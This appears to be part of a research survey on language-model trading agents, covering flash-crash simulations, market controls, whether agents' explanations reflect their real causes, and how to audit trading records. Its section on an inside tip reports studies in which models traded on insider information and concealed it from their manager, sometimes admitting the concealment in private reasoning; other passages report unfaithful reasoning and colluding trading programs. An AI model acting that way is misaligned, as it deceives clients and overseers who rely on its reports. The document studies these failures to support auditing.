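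Gemini's result for the 2013 message also depended on leakage. When the message named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, usually explaining that the message was a known hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A test using the original wording would have suggested that Gemini could judge doubtful news, when it had probably just remembered this item.

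The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

### Four hundred agents

Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a share worth $100 to see how these habits affect its price. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, with the agents' decisions staggered. It bought or sold with the probabilities measured for its model. "Value traders" bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100, and sold at the same rate when it was above.

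The researchers count a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, the false headline about an investigation rarely caused one (2% of runs). The crash rate rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models they used. On average, 400 agents pushed the price down by about 9.6%, and it recovered within minutes. The agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if the agents had done nothing.

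The crash depended on how fast the agents sold as well as how many shares they sold. When an ordinary seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price fell by only 2.6%, because the value traders buy at that rate once the price is $2.50 too low. The 400 agents also owned 120,000 shares in total, and about 93% of the agents saw the headline, so they sold about 112,000 shares in four minutes. That is 467 a second, which the value traders match only when the price is about $5.80 too low. The rest of the fall probably comes from the agents selling in blocks of 300 while rising volatility makes each sale move the price further.

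Agents could also worsen a fall they hadn't started. In one set of runs with no agents present, a larger seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, roughly as in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by 17.3%, because they sold as their losses grew. When they decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%. Luna agents made no difference, since they didn't react to prices.

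The researchers then varied the conditions to see what prevents the crash after the headline. Except in the row for mixed models, all the agents behaved like DeepSeek:

| Change to the simulation | Runs that crashed, 200 agents | Runs that crashed, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor mandate | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
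| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals (1–10 minutes) | 0% | 13% |

Mixing models barely helped, because all three usually sell on this headline. Giving agents different mandates helped more at first, because those told to be value investors or long-term savers held their shares. Spreading decisions over time helped most, but with 600 agents deciding at different intervals, 97% of runs still crashed. Each change raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not remove the risk.

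A weakness of this method is that the agents followed a table of probabilities, so the models were never shown the crash they were causing. Wang and Saxena checked whether this mattered by having Luna make over 10,000 live decisions at the simulated prices. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, as many as with the table.

### Halts and hard limits

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the model:

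- **An automatic halt** blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within one minute.
- **Hard limits** cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- **A second-source check** prevents an agent from acting on a headline until another source confirms it.

The table shows how far the price fell, on average, with 400 DeepSeek agents. The "ordinary seller" is the one who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes:

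| Controls | False headline | Ordinary seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source check works perfectly against the headline but does nothing when agents react to prices. It would also work less well in practice, because news sites often copy one another. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of headline runs crashed. The halt and the hard limits don't depend on what the model has read, and with both in place, no run crashed even when the check failed for half of the agents.

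Stop-losses, which are commonly recommended for a single account, can deepen a fall in price when every agent uses one. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger more stop-losses, and those triggered others. A limit that stops the agent from trading avoids this chain reaction, but the client still owns the shares and can lose more if the company really is in trouble.

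The simulation gives some support for halting agents even when bad news is true. In runs where the share's value really fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners did worse on average than investors who simply held their shares. But the simulation covers only one hour and one fall in value. A company whose value kept falling for weeks would be a harder test, because a halt might trap clients in their shares.

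The halt also has a drawback, because the agents' ordinary trades can trigger it on quiet days. It stopped trading an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

US exchanges already pause trading in a large company's shares if the price stays at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 simulation runs with 200 or 400 agents, the headline never triggered this pause, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price. The 2010-sized crash did trigger the pause, which reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%. The agents' own halt and limits reduced the fall to 9.2%, the same as with no agents.

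### Collusion without instructions

Agents can also act together because it is profitable. The main example is a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs colluded. According to Hansen and Lee, the programs earned more than they could have in a competitive market.

When many agents sell at once, an observer can't tell from the orders alone whether they are colluding, herding or making the same mistake. Profits give one clue, because collusion should benefit the traders involved, whereas the agents that sold on the false headline lost money for their owners. A tester with access to the agents could also hide the headline from some of them. Those agents shouldn't sell if a shared mistake caused the selling, at least until the price falls, but they might still sell with the others if the agents had learned to coordinate.

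Those traders were objective-driven algorithms that learned to collude during training. Language-driven agents usually don't learn this way, so the result doesn't show that they would collude too. It still shows that trading agents can collude without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Central banks and regulators are already concerned about agents acting alike. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. Hansen and Lee cite a 2024 report in which the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, said that widespread use of AI could make markets move together more.

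The simulations show how this could happen, but not how likely it is. Wang and Saxena estimate that a market five times as deep as theirs would crash with 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those agents would all have to own the same share, see the same false report and react within minutes. Nobody has published figures on how often real agents meet these conditions.

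On a live platform, the memecoin company's later agents favoured the assets that their software listed, which is some evidence of correlated behaviour. This shows that a shared display can steer many agents towards the same purchases, but not that their trades moved a large market.

Simulated markets also leave out how other traders adapt. Wang and Saxena's value traders know that the share is worth $100 and never run out of money. Real buyers wouldn't know whether the headline was false, so they might wait, and the price could fall further and recover more slowly. But professional traders might learn to recognise panicking agents and buy from them early, which would make the crash smaller. The simulations can't show which effect would be larger, or how losses spread to other shares, since they include only one. Their comparisons between controls are therefore more useful than the exact number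 of agents they need for a crash.

A regulator could learn more from real order records, but only if they identified the model, prompt and news source behind each order. It could then estimate the correlation ρ separately for agents that share a model and agents that don't, and see whether it rises on days with bad news. An average over calm days could miss that rise, which matters most in a crash.

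In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe language-model agents acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS (2026) listed the project as ongoing at its launch, with a prototype and a report to follow.

According to the poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers plan to look for the causes of correlated behaviour, study whether agents amplify stress, and compare them with rule-based agents. Wang and Saxena's experiment lacks that comparison. A group of 400 simple programs with a rule to sell everything after a bad headline would probably crash the simulated market too. Running both kinds of agent in the same market would help show how much of the danger comes from language models and how much from many programs selling at once.

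## Can the agent's own explanations be relied on?

A language-driven agent has no coded rules for an auditor to read, but it usually gives a reason for each order. This looks like an advantage over algorithms that learned to trade from data and provide none.

Suppose an agent sells 500 shares and writes, "The company's debt has doubled, so I am reducing the position." An auditor can ask three things about this sentence:

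- **Does it agree with the order?** It does here, because the agent sold.
- **Does it agree with the facts?** The auditor can look up whether the debt really doubled.
- **Did it cause the decision?** The agent might have sold even if the debt hadn't changed, for example because it had also read a worrying headline.

A reason can pass one of these checks and fail another. For instance, Lopez-Lira's speculator placed an order that didn't fit its own price forecast. Software can compare a reason with the order and the account, but finding out what caused the decision is much harder because no record contains the cause.

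### Obeying rules and explaining them

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, scored separately whether agents obeyed trading rules and whether they showed in writing that they understood the rules. Five models traded simulated accounts at live prices for 30 days in April and May 2026. Every four hours, they could trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares. Their hard rules included holding no more than 15% of the account in one asset and keeping at least 10% in cash, and their softer preferences included avoiding very small trades. With each decision, the agent had to list every rule it had checked and state whether the decision passed.

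Ordinary software checked the trades. The pass rate in the table is the share of decision rounds in which the agent met every hard rule. The compliance score is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how well the trades satisfied the preferences.

For the awareness score, another language model (Qwen3.5-397B) read what the agent had written. It gave one mark from 1 to 10 for identifying the relevant rules and another for handling conflicts between them. The score is the sum of the two marks divided by 20, so the lowest possible is 0.1.

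| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Compliance score | Awareness score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 0.85 | 0.62 | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 4.4% |

Gemini ranked first for both compliance and awareness, and Qwen ranked last for both. DeepSeek was the exception, ranking second for compliance but fourth of five for awareness. Two other auditing models also ranked it fourth for awareness, so this result doesn't depend on one auditor. But the auditors saw the software's verdict on the trades before giving their marks, which may have made the two scores look more alike than they are.

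An agent can follow all its instructions and still score low on awareness of the rules. On 2 May, the DeepSeek agent moved about $500 from one cryptocurrency to another, made some tiny sales, and satisfied every rule and preference. It mentioned no rules in 30 messages, so its awareness score was 0.1. An auditor couldn't tell whether it had checked the rules or been lucky. The agent cited no rules in 14 of its 163 scored rounds.

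On 19 April, the same agent stated in a thorough report that the cryptocurrencies ether and solana made up 15.10% and 15.43% of the account, above the 15% limit. To fix this, it sold some of each and put the money into bitcoin. The software found no breach. The agent's stated reason matched its orders and cited the right rule, but the account figures were wrong.

GPT-5.4 made an arithmetic mistake on 5 May. It wrote that solana (SOL) was about 13.66% of the account and that "adding $600 keeps SOL below the 15% cap". The account held a little over $10,000, so the purchase would add nearly 6 percentage points. The software calculated solana's share after the purchase as 19.44%.

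Even when an agent explained a mistake correctly, it sometimes made another. Qwen3-Max bought ether worth exactly 15% of its account, and the price then rose and pushed the holding over the limit. The agent explained this accurately, but in the same round it requested two purchases of solana, each sized at about 15% of the account, which the software counted as a combined 27.74%.

Compliance results alone can also mislead. On 1 May, the DeepSeek agent detected that its cash had fallen to 9.92% and its ether was at 15.06%, both outside their limits. It sold $60 of ether, which corrected both breaches, and it accurately reported the figures from before and after the sale. The software marked the round as failed because the account was in breach at the start, while the auditing model gave the explanation full marks.

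An agent can give a sound-looking reason for each position and still make a bad decision overall. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, had GPT-5.5 divide an account among 51 US shares every hour for 40 trading hours. At times, the model proposed putting a combined 160% of the account into two classes of shares in Google's parent company, whose prices move almost identically (correlation 0.994). It justified each position separately by that share's recent momentum. A risk check outside the model cut the combined position to below 11% of the account. An auditor who checked each reason separately could miss that the two positions were nearly equivalent.

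*Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of agents that deal with manipulative counterparties, describes a similar pattern. In one of its tests, the agents' main error was drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from evidence they had read correctly.

### Testing what caused a decision

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what caused the decision. *Loyal Agents* instead uses the word to mean that an agent's sources support its claims. An agent could score highly by that definition and still leave out what caused its decision.

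An explanation can be false and still be faithful. The DeepSeek agent that reported a non-existent breach may really have sold because of it.

An agent's written reason can influence its trade order only if the agent writes the reason first, as Ouyang and Sui's agents did with their forecasts.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to show the danger of asking a model for its reasons afterwards. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks for the number. If the software uses random sampling only for that last answer, repeated games can produce different numbers even though everything before it was identical. The model therefore can't have settled on each game's number in advance. Similarly, if an investigator asks an agent on Friday why it bought on Monday, the model writes a new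 answer, which may not match whatever led to the purchase.

An agent's stated reason may not have affected its decision, even if the agent wrote it before acting. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and reasons for using tools can be plausible without having determined the outcome. To find out whether a reason mattered, a tester has to change something and see whether the decision and the explanation change with it.

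The usual method is to plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add that a Stanford professor favours a different answer, chosen at random.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor.

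*Thought Branches* (2025) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that affected its answer. Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning before a shorter final answer, so a tester can look for the hint in both places. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this for 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model (one whose developer publishes the model itself):

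| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have found no sign of the hint in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for someone who also read the reasoning. An auditor should therefore ask for the full reasoning as well as the short reason given with the order.

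These figures probably overstate how faithful the reasoning is, because the study searched for keywords and a model can mention a hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies a stricter standard. It uses model judges to decide whether the reasoning depends on the hint, and a model that mentions the hint only to dismiss it doesn't pass.

An omission doesn't always make an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, an agent might look at a company's debt because of a headline, then sell because of the debt. An explanation that mentions only the debt would be incomplete, but it would still give a real cause of the sale.

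*Thought Branches* examines such cases by *resampling*, which means restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and letting it finish many times to see how particular sentences change the mix of answers. A tester could do the same with a trading agent. If the agent buys just as often after the tester removes the sentence "Trading volume confirms the rise" from its reasoning, that sentence probably wasn't why it bought.

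The hint test also works for trading, as long as the tester allows for the agent's decisions varying between runs. Suppose an agent sells in 20 of 100 runs on the same market report. The tester adds a line saying that a famous investor has sold the share, and the agent now sells in 60 of 100 runs. Only 10 of the 60 explanations for selling mention the investor. About 20 of the 60 sales would have happened without the added line. Even if none of the explanations for those 20 sales mention the investor, roughly 30 other explanations left out the investor's sale when it had changed the decision.

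Tests that a client runs for other purposes can provide the same evidence. In the worked test plan, replacing a real company's name with an invented one made the agent less willing to buy. If its original explanations cited only the company's accounts, they left out the effect of the name.

Counting what explanations mention is easier but less informative. *LiveTradeBench* uses a second model to label whether each day's reasoning refers to the agent's holdings, past prices or news. These labels show what agents write about, but a tester would have to change the news to learn whether it affects their trades.

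The published rates come from question-and-answer tests, so a client can't tell from them how often a trading agent's explanations are unfaithful. The client would have to measure that with the agent's own mandate and market reports.

### A trader with an inside tip

An agent can also give a misleading explanation that protects its profit. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated firm. According to Shkolnikov, the model received an inside tip about a company, traded on it and left the tip out of its report to a fictional manager, although the prompt didn't tell it to lie.

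Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, tried the same scenario on seven later open-weight models. The instructions ranged from ethical to ruthless, and the pressures included a threat to the firm's survival. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a trade, and one made the decision and reported it. The researchers ran every combination 100 times:

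| Share of all runs | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Also hid this in the report and kept it up when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were much more likely than single agents to make the trade. But of those that made it, 88% of single agents and 91% of teams gave a false explanation and stuck to it (the second row divided by the first).

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B's private reasoning differed from its report, much as reasoning and answers differed in the hint tests. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it had used the tip and would hide this. It then reported to its manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity in market trends. An auditor who read only the report would have been misled, because the real basis for the trade was in the private reasoning.

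Teams of agents told to behave ethically still kept up the deception in 80% of runs when the firm's survival was at stake. Onyame and colleagues reduced this to 3% by training the models on honesty examples unrelated to insider trading. They first trained a small model, then used its word-by-word predictions to correct a larger model's text.

Averaged over all conditions, a simpler form of honesty training reduced the share of team runs with an insider trade from 68% to 37%, and the share with lasting deception from 62% to 30%. Most of the drop in deception came from fewer insider trades. Among teams that still made the trade, about 81% kept up the false account, compared with 91% before. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an agent trained for honesty will admit to a forbidden trade.

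These models have at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025. The study didn't test any leading commercial models, so its results may not apply to the ones in use today.

Shkolnikov also disputes what the original experiment revealed about the model. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the tempting tip, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. He describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. The program would look deceitful in a quarter of runs without any intention to deceive.

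A false report is a problem for the client whether or not the agent meant to deceive, but the intention affects what the auditor should expect next. Shkolnikov suggests comparing how often an agent denies an insider trade that happened with how often it admits one that didn't. Only the denial protects the agent's gains. If the agent makes both errors equally often, its reports are unreliable in general, but if it mostly makes false denials, they are least trustworthy when it has made an insider trade.

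### Warning signs before a loss

An explanation might be useful as a warning even if it doesn't give the true cause of a trade. Xue looked for such warnings using TradeArena, a test system that records an agent's reasons, intended trades, risk checks and executed orders. In the main sample of eight runs, language models traded the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether, making 52 weekly decisions per run. Xue marked 80 points of failure, ten per run, and compared the four decisions before each one with decisions at other times.

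Software converted each written plan into a list of numbers representing its content. Xue then calculated the *effective rank* of groups of plans, which is roughly the number of independent ways they differ. The effective rank is low if an agent keeps making similar arguments. It was lower before 97.5% of the failures with one method of converting the text, and before 85% with another. Xue interprets this as the agent considering a narrower range of decisions before it loses money.

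In a control with a larger set of 20 runs, the agents' vocabulary stayed about as varied as before, so they weren't simply repeating the same words. In another control, Xue added random noise to the prices and combined the noisy prices with the text. The combined signal could still be used to distinguish decisions before a failure from ordinary ones. But its effective rank fell consistently only after Xue added the noise, which makes that drop hard to interpret.

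In the most revealing control, three models gave only their target holdings, with no reasons. The table shows how accurately each signal separated decisions before a loss from normal ones, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Model | Text, with reasons | Intended trades, with reasons | Text, no reasons | Intended trades, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 55% | 50% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 57% | 50% | 59% |
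| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 61% | 50% | 64% |

When the models gave no written reasons, GPT-5.5's intended trades became a strong signal in place of the text, but the other two models' intended trades were only slightly better than guessing. A firm that stops asking for reasons could therefore lose a warning that the trades don't provide.

Xue also reports a signal in hidden states, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Xue measured these in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, after feeding it the recorded texts and target holdings. The developers of the trading models don't give access to those models' hidden states. The result therefore shows that another model can detect the change in the recorded decisions, but not what was happening inside GPT-5.5 or Gemini when they traded.

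The evidence is also weaker than the count of 80 failures suggests. Eight runs of 52 decisions make 416 decisions, and the four decisions before each failure add up to 320. Either many of these four-decision periods overlap, or about three-quarters of all decisions fall just before a failure. A group of four texts can also look less varied than a larger group simply because it is smaller. Comparing these periods with groups of four randomly chosen weeks would help rule this out, but Xue doesn't list this control. Xue doesn't claim that the signal is ready to predict losses in live trading, and a client shouldn't use it that way.

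### Language models as auditors

Agents can write thousands of explanations a month, so firms will want other models to read them. Zhao and colleagues' three auditing models ranked the agents' explanations similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, and none favoured the agent from its own company. But their scores differed. For awareness, Qwen3.5 gave Gemini 0.88, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it 0.78 and GPT-5.5 gave it 0.65. If a firm required a score of 0.7, Gemini would pass or fail depending on the auditor.

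Xue tested five models on a wider range of audit tasks, such as finding orders that a risk check had changed and rejecting claims that the evidence didn't support. The models scored 76–88% on the standard tasks and 74–80% on harder ones designed to make them overstate the evidence. Every model had at least one serious failure. They often spotted mechanical facts in a record, but misleading wording could lead them to accept an unsupported claim.

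A firm can use such a model to decide which explanations a person should read first. It shouldn't use the model to clear an agent, especially since the code reviewer that Wang and colleagues tested accepted every silent failure it examined. If a rule can be checked with arithmetic, ordinary software should check it.

### Why keep explanations?

Explanations can help an investigator decide what to check even when they prove nothing. The DeepSeek agent claimed that ether was 15.10% of the account, which gives the investigator a specific number to trace. The software may have supplied old holdings, or the model may have miscalculated. Without the explanation, the investigator would see only two small sales and a small purchase that broke no rules, and would have no reason to look further.

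A fluent explanation can mislead an investigator. The Llama agent's explanation about market trends could prompt a long review of its market analysis, when the investigator should be looking at the messages the agent received. It is safer to start with everything the agent saw before the trade, then compare its stated reasons with the account's records.

A developer can also ask the agent for reasons that are easier to check. A statement such as "I am managing risk carefully" gives an investigator almost nothing to test. A more useful format would require the agent to state the current holding, the size of the order, the expected holding afterwards, the source of each fact and what would have changed the decision. The agent should give these details before it writes the order.

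With that format, GPT-5.4 would have had to state that it held 13.66% in solana, was buying $600 more and expected to end up below 15%. The executor could have calculated the total itself, found it was above 19% and rejected the order.

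## How can the record of an agent's trading be audited?

An auditor mostly compares what the agent wrote with records that the agent couldn't write, as Zhao and colleagues' software did with GPT-5.4's solana purchase. This requires a *trace*, the linked record of what an agent saw, decided, ordered, executed, held and reported.

Tian and colleagues developed a method for auditing traces and applied it to the simulated accounts on DGrid AI's own platform. Their unit is the account-round, meaning one turn by one account. Each round should leave seven records:

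trace = (market data, account before, decision, orders, receipts, account after, report)

The decision is the model's full answer, which includes a reason and any orders. The receipts show which orders the executor filled and which it rejected. The model then gets the receipts and writes a report on what happened.

Keeping these records separate helps the auditor find where an error began. Suppose an agent orders 100 units and its holdings don't change. If the receipt shows that the order was rejected, the account is correct. In that case, the agent has made a false report only if it claims to have bought the units.

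### One purchase and four checks

Suppose an agent has $10,000 in cash and nothing else. It proposes to buy 100 units of a cryptocurrency at $62 each and promises that at least 40% of the account will be in cash afterwards. The executor fills the order at $62 and charges a $6.20 fee.

*Decision validity* is a check on the answer's format. The answer must contain a reason and a list of orders, each with a permitted asset, a direction and a positive quantity. This answer passes, and so would one with a correctly formatted order that the agent couldn't afford.

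*Reconciliation* means recomputing cash and holdings from recorded executions to check the stated account. Write *D* = 1 for a purchase and *D* = −1 for a sale. Then, adding up over all filled orders:

cash after = cash before − Σ(*D* × order value + fee)

holdings after = holdings before + Σ(*D* × quantity)

Here the cash should be $10,000 − ($6,200 + $6.20) = $3,793.80, and the agent should hold 100 units. If the executor's record shows the same figures, the account reconciles. If it shows $3,800 in cash, the software left out the $6.20 fee.

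*Commitment adherence* is whether the agent kept its numerical promises. The account's total value, or equity, is now $3,793.80 + $6,200 = $9,993.80. The cash share is therefore

$3,793.80 / $9,993.80 = 37.96%

This is below 40%, so the agent broke its promise. It could have kept the promise by buying at most 96.7 units. Nothing unexpected happened in the market, so an executor that did this calculation before the trade could have rejected the order.

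*Report accuracy* checks that the agent's report gives the correct cash, equity, holdings and number of filled orders, according to the receipts and the account. If the agent reports $3,793.80 in cash, $9,993.80 in equity, 100 units and one filled order, it passes. A client would still have to look back at the original decision to discover the broken promise.

### Missing evidence and the overall results

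Some checks have no answer. The provider's service may fail before the model replies, or the latest price may be too old to value the account. Tian and colleagues call these cases unscorable and count them as neither passes nor failures. A reply in the wrong format does count as a failure. The rates are:

decision validity = valid decisions / scorable decisions

commitment adherence = promises kept / scorable promises

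report accuracy = accurate reports / scorable reports

The main test covered 7,299 cryptocurrency account-rounds from 30 September to 7 October 2026. A pilot on 28 and 29 September covered 310 account-rounds in US shares and exchange-traded funds.

| | Cryptocurrency | Shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid decisions | 7,052 of 7,244 (97.35%) | 297 of 309 (96.12%) |
| Accounts whose cash and holdings reconciled | 7,299 of 7,299 | 310 of 310 |
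| Promises kept | 2,892 of 3,065 (94.36%) | 196 of 202 (97.03%) |
| Unscorable promises | 2 | 53 |
| Accurate reports | 6,597 of 7,265 (90.81%) | 274 of 309 (88.67%) |

Of the 255 promises in the pilot, 53 could not be scored. If the agents had broken all 53, adherence would have been 77%, not 97%. An auditor who scored them against old prices without disclosing it would have made missing evidence look like success.

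The platform's software made the simulated trades and also kept the accounts, so the perfect reconciliation score shows that the software's arithmetic was consistent and is not evidence about the models. When an agent trades real money, the auditor should get the list of executions from the exchange or broker and compare it with the executor's list.

The DeepSeek V3.2 route had the largest gap between two checks, with valid decisions 98.73% of the time but accurate reports only 14.33% of the time. Of the 668 failed reports across all ten routes, software couldn't read 395 because of formatting errors, and another 271 were readable but had wrong or missing fields. The study doesn't break these causes down by model, so it's unclear how often DeepSeek V3.2 misunderstood its account.

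One DeepSeek report from 3 October gave the correct cash, equity and holdings, and its written summary correctly stated that no orders had been executed, but the field for filled orders contained 2. The model may have included orders from earlier rounds, although the instructions covered only the current one. In another round without orders, the same field contained 1,584,655,368.

An agent that reports accurately can still trade badly. In the week-long cryptocurrency session, MiniMax M2.5 had a perfect reporting score but the largest loss of the ten, at 1.4%.

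### When agents break their promises

Adherence looked much worse when agents tried to trade. They kept 97.56% of their promises in rounds where they proposed no orders, but only 62.63% in rounds where they proposed at least one. Dividing the second group by what the executor did changes the picture:

| Cryptocurrency rounds | Promises kept | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| No orders proposed | 2,716 of 2,784 | 97.56% |
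| Orders proposed | 176 of 281 | 62.63% |
| – executor blocked them | 37 of 131 | 28.24% |
| – executor let them through | 139 of 150 | 92.67% |

The last row is all rounds with orders minus the blocked rounds. Blocked orders account for 94 of the 105 broken promises in rounds where agents tried to trade.

The platform requires at least 20% of the account in cash, no more than 30% in one asset and no more than 80% in all assets together. If a proposal fails any check, the executor rejects all its orders. It would have rejected the purchase in the worked example because that purchase put 62% of the account in one asset. Suppose an agent with 25% in cash proposes a sale and promises to hold 40% in cash afterwards. If the executor blocks the sale because another holding would still be too large, the cash stays at 25% and the promise counts as broken.

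The 62.63% figure mostly reflects trades that never happened. The executor still blocked 87 of the 219 valid proposals that contained orders, which is a problem. An auditor should report that number separately from broken promises.

The auditor should also not treat every failed check as an attempted violation. The executor's checks failed in 1,094 rounds, but in 760 of them the agent had given a valid response that proposed no trades. In most of those 760 rounds, price changes had pushed the existing holdings outside the limits.

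Promises were optional, and agents made them in only 25.13% of valid decisions. GPT-5.4 made at least one every time and kept 1,005 of 1,007. GLM-5.3 made only four in the whole test and kept them all, but by the formula used earlier for tests with no violations, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. GLM's 100% is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than GPT-5.4's 99.8%.

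The agent shouldn't choose what a client's audit tests. If the mandate requires holding 40% in cash, the auditor should check the cash holding in every round, whether or not the agent mentions it. The less precise parts of a mandate need other tests, because an agent told to be a value investor could buy the most overpriced share on the market and still pass all four of these checks.

### Checking the text

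The report check covers only the numbers, not the written summary. If the DeepSeek agent had made the opposite mistake and put the right number in the field but a false statement in the summary, it would have passed.

*AStockArena* (2026), another test of financial agents, checks more of what they write. It audited 1,070 decision points at which agents traded and found that 73% had a gap in at least one of eight checks. Missing evidence and conflicting citations were common. Qwen3 235B gave a valid report every time, but its descriptions didn't match the account entries at 25% of the points. A version of Qwen3 235B had a perfect reporting score on the DGrid AI platform. The markets and report formats differed, but the comparison suggests that correct numbers don't guarantee a correct description.

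*AStockArena* also found a higher proportion of gaps at points where agents traded than across all points. An agent that usually does nothing can therefore have a good average even if its trades are poorly recorded.

A firm that uses another language model to check the text should be careful about what that model reads. In *ReguSim* (2026), Claude Fable reviewed 256 recorded orders, half of which rule-checking software had rejected. It wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 rejected orders when given the account, the rules and the order, and 19 when also given the trading agent's reasons. Explicit instructions on what to check reduced this to 2, even with the reasons included. It didn't reject any good orders in any of the three conditions.

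A reviewing model should therefore judge the order before it sees the agent's argument for it.

### Hygentra's audit of its own agents

In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) audited four agents built by their own company, Hygentra. The agents used momentum, reversal, breakout and trend-following strategies, mostly in cryptocurrencies. They closed 2,627 positions between 12 February and 27 August 2026, 2,144 of them simulated and 483 with real orders.

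Each position had a stop-loss, or stop for short, set as a percentage. The researchers ran five tests of whether the agents followed their rules. All four agents did well, but the last column gives other behaviour that could produce the same result:

| Test | Result | What else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Losses stay within the original stop | 97.5% of total losses did | Random trades with an executor that closes them at the stop |
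| Stops stay the same in volatile markets | True for three agents; the fourth used tighter stops | An agent with a fixed stop in its prompt |
| Stops don't widen after losses | No agent widened them | An agent that doubles the size of its position after a loss |
| Agents don't trade more often after losses | The share of trades that followed a loss matched the overall share of losses | An agent that rushes back into the market after a loss |
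| No more than five positions are open at once | True in 23 of 24 runs | An agent whose executor rejects a sixth position |

The first test shows the difficulty most clearly. The model chooses the asset, direction, stop and profit target within a framework that people designed, and Hygentra's software carries out the entries and exits. Because the software closes losing trades, the model has no chance to hold on to them. The typical losing trade closed almost exactly at its stop. That is good evidence that the software worked, which is useful for a client to know, but a model that picked trades at random would have received the same score.

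The third test measures risk by the stop. A 1% stop risks $10 on a $1,000 position and $20 on a $2,000 position. Hygentra's data lack the position size for about 89% of trades, so the test can't rule out that agents increased their risk by trading larger amounts. For the same reason, nobody can reconcile these accounts or calculate their drawdowns from the data.

The fourth test hardly measures how quickly an agent trades. If an agent holds one position at a time and loses on 57 of 100 trades, about 57% of its trades will follow a loss whether it waits a minute or a month between trades, because each trade except the last has exactly one trade after it. Hygentra's agents could hold several positions at once, so the share of their trades that follow a loss need not match their loss rate as closely. A better test would compare how long an agent waits after losses with how long it waits after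 wins.

The reversal agent failed the fifth test in one run, when it held up to seven positions and stayed above the limit of five for 28 days. Whatever the company had intended, five wasn't a hard limit in that run. The agent was also the most profitable of the four, so a client who looked only at returns would have had no reason to investigate.

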